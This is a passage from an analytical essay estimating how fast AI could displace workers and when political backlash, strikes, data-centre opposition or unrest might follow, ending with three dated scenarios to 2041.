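Whom employers hire within each occupation is a better place to look. Esposito and Zhang expect slow displacement to appear there before it shows in an industry's payroll, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap there.

### When layoffs become unavoidable

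An occupation can shrink without layoffs if enough people leave it and employers don't replace them. To halve in T years, it has to shrink each year by

1 − 0.5^(1/T)

That is 13% a year for five years, 4.5% for fifteen and 1.4% for fifty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many workers leave each occupation, not counting those who only change employers. Across all occupations, about 11% of workers leave each year. Roughly 4% retire or otherwise stop working, and 7% move to a different occupation.

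At that rate, employers who wanted to halve an occupation over fifty years could still replace about seven of every eight people who left. Over fifteen years, they could replace about six in ten. Over five years, they would have to lay people off even if they hired nobody.

The figures behind these averages vary widely. The next table uses approximate rates from the bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034. It shows layoffs as a share of the original workforce, assuming that employers hire nobody.

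| Occupation | Leave each year | Fastest halving without layoffs | Layoffs if it halves in 5 years | Layoffs if it halves in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 13% | 5 years | Almost none | None |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 10% | 7 years | 11% | None |
| Accountants | 7% | 10 years | 23% | None |
| Software developers | 5% | 14 years | 31% | None |
| Lawyers | 3% | 23 years | 38% | 17% |

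Call centres could therefore lose half their jobs in five years with hardly any layoffs, but law firms would need more than fifteen years to do the same. Workers tend to have trained longest in the occupations with the lowest turnover.

Even without layoffs, a complete hiring freeze would shut out everyone who has just trained for the occupation. The effect would resemble the present decline among young workers but be far more severe. The calculation also assumes that jobs disappear evenly across the country. If one large employer closes, its staff lose their jobs regardless of how many people retire elsewhere, as happened in towns that competed with Chinese factories.

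Turnover would also probably fall when employers most needed it. If AI reduced demand for many occupations at once and nobody could switch occupations, only the 4% who stop working each year would leave. Halving employment in an average occupation in five years would then require employers to lay off more than a third of its workers, and even halving it in fifteen would require some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, so employers may already be less able to cut jobs without layoffs.

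### The warning of 10–20% unemployment

The most prominent forecast of rapid job loss came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was about 4% when the first year ended, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 4% unemployment means nearly 7 million out of work. Reaching 10% by May 2030 would take another 10 million, an average of about 240,000 a month from now. Reaching 20% by then would take about 650,000 a month. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in about two years, so a rise of six points in three and a half years is possible. But that recession followed a financial crisis that cut spending across the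 economy, whereas a rise caused by AI would have to happen while companies are investing heavily in AI.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would also be unlikely to raise unemployment to the 20% in Amodei's warning. In ADP's data, workers aged 22 to 25 in the two groups most exposed to AI held about 4% of jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by about two percentage points. Some entry-level workers are older, but even if one job in ten were entry-level and white-collar, losing half would raise unemployment only to about 9%. To reach 20%, AI would have to replace many experienced workers too, and their employment has shown no comparable decline so far.

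Layoffs attributed to AI would have to double about every seven months to add 10 million unemployed by May 2030, starting from 14,000 a month and assuming that nobody who lost a job found another. They seem to have grown about that fast between 2025 and 2026, but from a small base, and the growth may partly reflect a fashion for blaming AI. Most people who lose a job find another, so layoffs would have to grow even faster. Cuts in hiring could account for some of the added unemployment.

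SIEPR replies to Amodei that there is currently little evidence of significant job losses from AI. That fairly describes 2026 but doesn't rule out a sharp rise by 2030, and SIEPR calls the early evidence "hardly the last word". In Esposito and Zhang's model, even a sudden efficiency gain, which the payroll data rule out so far, would raise unemployment only to a little over 8% if every lost hour came from someone losing a job. A larger gain could raise unemployment further, but it would have to spread through firms much faster than AI has until now.

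Even Amodei's lowest figure would require about as many job losses as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, but roughly twenty years sooner.

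## When could social upheaval come?

Upheaval over AI could begin before many people have lost their jobs to it. Opposition has already started in the United States, though it does not yet amount to upheaval. Voters are blocking data centres, mainly over electricity bills and pollution, and unions are keeping robotaxis out of several states to protect existing jobs.

### Why the reaction could come early or late

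People act on the fear of losing their jobs, as well as on actually losing them. A drivers' union declared a "state of emergency" for London's 100,000 private-hire drivers before robotaxi trials had begun there, according to Highways News' *Union declares “state of emergency” over robotaxis*. If robotaxis replaced 1% of those drivers, 1,000 people would lose work, but all 100,000 would have reason to worry.

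Job losses also become visible quickly. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and everyone knows 30 workers well. If the losses were spread randomly, a person would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of knowing someone who had lost their job. If 5% of workers lost their jobs, the chance would be 79%. Real losses cluster, so nearly everyone in a hard-hit town could know someone affected while national unemployment had barely changed.

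Some people object less to the technology than to who profits from it. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which could cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a campaigner from El Paso said that rural voters saw the same people close schools for lack of money and give billions to data centres.

Some evidence from Europe suggests that vulnerability to automation affects how people vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied industrial robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. According to Bean (2026), in *They Think Ai Requires Fascism to Work*, they found that people more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. The researchers measured vulnerability, so their result doesn't depend on people having already lost their jobs.

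Savings and severance pay also delay the reaction by postponing hardship, as does unemployment benefit, which most American states pay for up to 26 weeks. The reaction is slower too if employers stop hiring instead of laying people off, because the young people who miss out have no workplace or union in which to organise, and many can stay in education or live with their parents.

Elections are also held on fixed dates. If a wave of layoffs began in January 2029, the first workers laid off would run out of unemployment benefits that July. Voters couldn't elect a new Congress until November 2030, and a new president wouldn't normally take office until January 2033. In areas that competed with Chinese imports, the first clear shift in congressional seats took about nine years to appear.

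### Attacks on robotaxis

People have attacked robotaxis for several years, but there is little sign that jobs were the motive. In February 2024 a crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown for unclear reasons (Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*). That July, prosecutors charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism over slashed Waymo tyres (OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024)). In June 2025 crowds in Los Angeles burned more Waymo cars during protests against immigration raids (Fortune, 2025).

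The attacks have continued this year. In May, men smashed the windows of a Waymo with a passenger inside, according to the AI Incident Database. In July, Los Angeles police arrested a man for attacking another Waymo (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). Denver police suspect a single man of egging Waymo cars about 30 times since September (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). By comparison, Swing rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in half a year.

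### Drivers' protests and strikes

Drivers have protested about jobs, but in small numbers. Several dozen opponents of Waymo rallied in Boston in July 2025, where a Teamsters official said drivers' jobs were "under attack" (GBH (2025)). In San Francisco, about two dozen people protested in January 2026, mainly about safety and unfair treatment (Insurance Journal's *Rideshare Drivers Protest Robotaxis as California Considers More Regulations* (2026)). London drivers repeatedly interrupted a London Assembly hearing in June over their livelihoods, safety and congestion (TaxiPoint's *Private hire drivers HALT London Assembly meeting in protest*).

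Unions have achieved much more in legislatures. By May 2026 they had helped block bills favourable to self-driving companies in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). They cited job losses, road safety and local control. Bills also fail for other reasons, so the unions may not have been decisive in every state.

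Massachusetts has one of the strongest campaigns against driverless cars. Unions there back a bill that would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle (Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025)). Boston councillors have proposed a similar rule, and would also bar the cars until the city has studied how they would affect drivers' jobs (Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025)). Either rule would work much like a ban, because a robotaxi with a paid operator saves little labour.

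This spring the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits pressure from labour leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 drivers. The labour leaders succeeded before Waymo had taken any passengers from those drivers in the state.

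The best-known strikes over AI were also partly about the future. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Both wanted limits on AI and won some. They also wanted better pay and more of the income from streaming. Video-game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly over AI copies of their voices and movements. All three groups had strong unions, which most office workers lack.

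### Data centres and the November elections

Opposition to data centres is much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The $130 billion overstates the damage to the industry because it includes the full value of delayed projects.

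In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centres (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). On 3 November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). These votes probably exaggerate national hostility to data centres, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

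Prices and local conditions were the main grievances of voters who opposed data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists utility costs and pollution. The Monterey Park measure promised to protect air, drinking water and public health. Job loss hardly featured in any of these campaigns.

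Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. The two findings are compatible, because a voter can name several major factors and would often have voted the same way without one of them. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its result doesn't distinguish fear for jobs from anger about electricity bills.

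Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Two of the groups most critical of the industry opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost, though some might have lost anyway in such a one-sided election. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI mattered mainly through broader issues, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy.

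### Do people act on what they tell pollsters?

In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to act, and hardly any Americans called technology the country's main problem at the end of 2025.

Londoners show how opinion and behaviour can differ. In June, 42% of 1,053 residents surveyed by YouGov opposed robotaxis (London Assembly). Four months later, more than 100,000 people were on Uber's waiting list to try one, according to *Motstånd växer mot självkörande bilar i London* ("Resistance grows to self-driving cars in London"; Stenlund, 2026).

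Opinion turned into action most clearly over data centres. In March, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they would oppose building one (Daily Caller News Foundation), and voters then rejected them in all but one of the places where they could vote on the matter. A data centre needs land, power and often a local permit, so opponents have something specific to vote against. A clerk who loses work to an AI agent doesn't, because the employer can rent an agent that runs in a data centre in another state.

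National politicians could give that clerk someone to blame. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggests watching whether a politician who campaigns on AI comes to dominate either party, as Donald Trump did by campaigning on trade.

### Forecasts of unrest and emergency measures

Almost no one has published a dated forecast of unrest over AI. The closest are the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's judgments about government action and political breakdown, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

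| Event | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% by 2040 |

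The experts gave a 25% chance that the harmful event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it ever happens gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031. Such an event could lead to emergency laws even with full employment, and some panelists expected warning events to prompt protective rules.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models for reasons unrelated to jobs. This didn't count as restricting a release, because both models had already been released, but it shows that a government can act against an AI system within days.

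*We Must Act Now*, a statement that economists and technologists signed in July, names large-scale job displacement as a risk, but Silicon Canals points out that it has no employment forecast or timetable. The warning rests on the signatories' judgment and on the fact that some of them work at AI companies. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's economic effect is low, said in China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) that AI would be "really disruptive" if it did what robots did to manufacturing, but in less time.

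Other economists expect no such shock. A month earlier, a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists found that half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs. Five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

### How politics could change the pace

Political reactions could also slow AI down, which would postpone some of the job losses people fear. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

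In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period alone would slow progress only a little. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months, and each one makes research 20% faster than the one before. With a 90-day wait, researchers would work with the older model for half the time. Their average speed would be 1.1 times what the older model allows, instead of 1.2 times, so progress would be about 8% slower. The wait would give evaluators three months to find problems but give workers almost no extra time to adapt. Blocking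 a training run could slow progress much more.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of the few that could easily afford to comply, although the plan would restrict it too. Gage describes a wider group of investors and technology executives who think regulation entrenches the leading companies and helps China. American rules would do little to slow Chinese laboratories, which is why the employees' letter asks for an international effort.

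Local votes on data centres might slow AI more than the waiting period, a law written for that purpose, even if voters only want lower electricity bills. Hashim reports that after the elections, Goldman Sachs warned of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If companies had planned to double their capacity in a year and 45% of that growth came late, they would end the year with 1.55 times today's capacity. They might make up some of the shortfall by building elsewhere.

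### Retraining and income support

Governments could also soften the losses. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, while 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The general public supported all three.

Much of the American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Karger and colleagues cite Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), who studied one part of the programme, the wage insurance that makes up part of the difference when an older worker takes a lower-paid job. They found that this insurance shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. Workers qualified at 50, so the researchers could compare people who had lost their jobs just before and just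 after that age.

Results for retraining are less consistent. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient or strict officials more or less by chance. Those who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage disappeared by the end. A 2012 evaluation for the US government found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants earned less than similar workers.

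Wage insurance and retraining both work only if there are other jobs to take, and retraining also requires guessing which jobs will last. At the recent pace, AI agents' time horizon would double six times during a two-year course. Retraining therefore suits a slow transition better than a fast one, in which people would need income first.

Income support may also affect politics directly. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Thiemo Fetzer, 2019) found that support for the UK Independence Party rose more in the districts that lost most from benefit cuts after 2010. This suggests that withdrawing help during a difficult period can make an electoral revolt more likely, although the evidence concerns cuts rather than new benefits.

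### Three dated paths

The three paths in this table are the author's own scenarios, not a published forecast. They start in December 2026 and differ in how fast AI improves and how fast firms reorganise around it.

| | Five years, to 2031 | Ten years, to 2036 | Fifteen years, to 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speedup compounds | Stays at about twice the old pace | Falls back towards the old pace |
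| Firms | Hand whole processes to agents within a few years | Take about as long as they are taking to adopt AI now | Reorganise department by department |
| Who loses work first | Office workers of all ages | Young office workers, then drivers | Young office workers, then manual workers |
| Form of upheaval | Mass layoffs and emergency laws | Electoral revolt and strikes | Local unrest after long wage stagnation, or none |
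| When | 2029–31 | 2032–36 | Late 2030s, if at all |

**The five-year path** requires a superhuman AI researcher by about 2028, and agents reliable enough that firms no longer need people to check most of their work. It also requires firms to trust the agents quickly and governments not to slow them down. Few robots would be available by 2031, so displaced office workers would compete for driving and manual jobs.

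The clearest early sign would be falling employment among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, which hasn't happened so far. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI would have to keep doubling every seven months, from about 14,000 a month now to 56,000 a month in early 2028. METR's next estimates should also show AI improving at about four times the old pace by late 2027. The November 2028 presidential election would then come after voters could see job losses starting but before most had happened, and the winner would have to deal with them in 2029.

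**The ten-year path** requires AI progress to stay fast without accelerating further. Firms would hand over whole processes to AI about as fast as they are adopting it now, a pace that takes roughly nine years. Robotaxi rides would double every 18 months, from about 4 million a week at the end of 2030 to 64 million at the end of 2036, slightly more than today's American ride-hailing market. Drivers and office workers would then be looking for new jobs at the same time.

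By the end of 2029, the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations should have passed 30% and spread to people in their thirties. Pay in those occupations should be falling behind prices, and robotaxis should be providing about 2.5 million rides a week. The 2032 presidential election would be the first in which many voters had lost work or pay to AI. A recession before then could make firms replace hiring freezes with layoffs.

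**The fifteen-year path** requires AI research to slow down, either because the easiest improvements run out or governments restrict it. Agents would remain unreliable enough to need checking, and firms would take most of the period to reorganise. Most occupations could then shrink through retirement and turnover. Pay might lag behind output for years, as it did during Engels' pause, and young people would have fewer ways into office work.

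By 2031, progress on METR's measure should have slowed towards its old pace, and the gap for young workers should have settled near 20%. Self-driving cars should still provide less than a tenth of ride-hailing trips. Manual workers would come under pressure later. If American factories make 1.5 million humanoid robots a year by 2035, as JPMorgan forecasts, cleaners and warehouse workers could begin to lose jobs in the second half of the 2030s.

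A recession could bring on upheaval sooner on any of these paths, much as poor harvests helped set off the attacks of 1811 and 1830. Wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits could delay it, but only if legislators passed them before the layoffs began.
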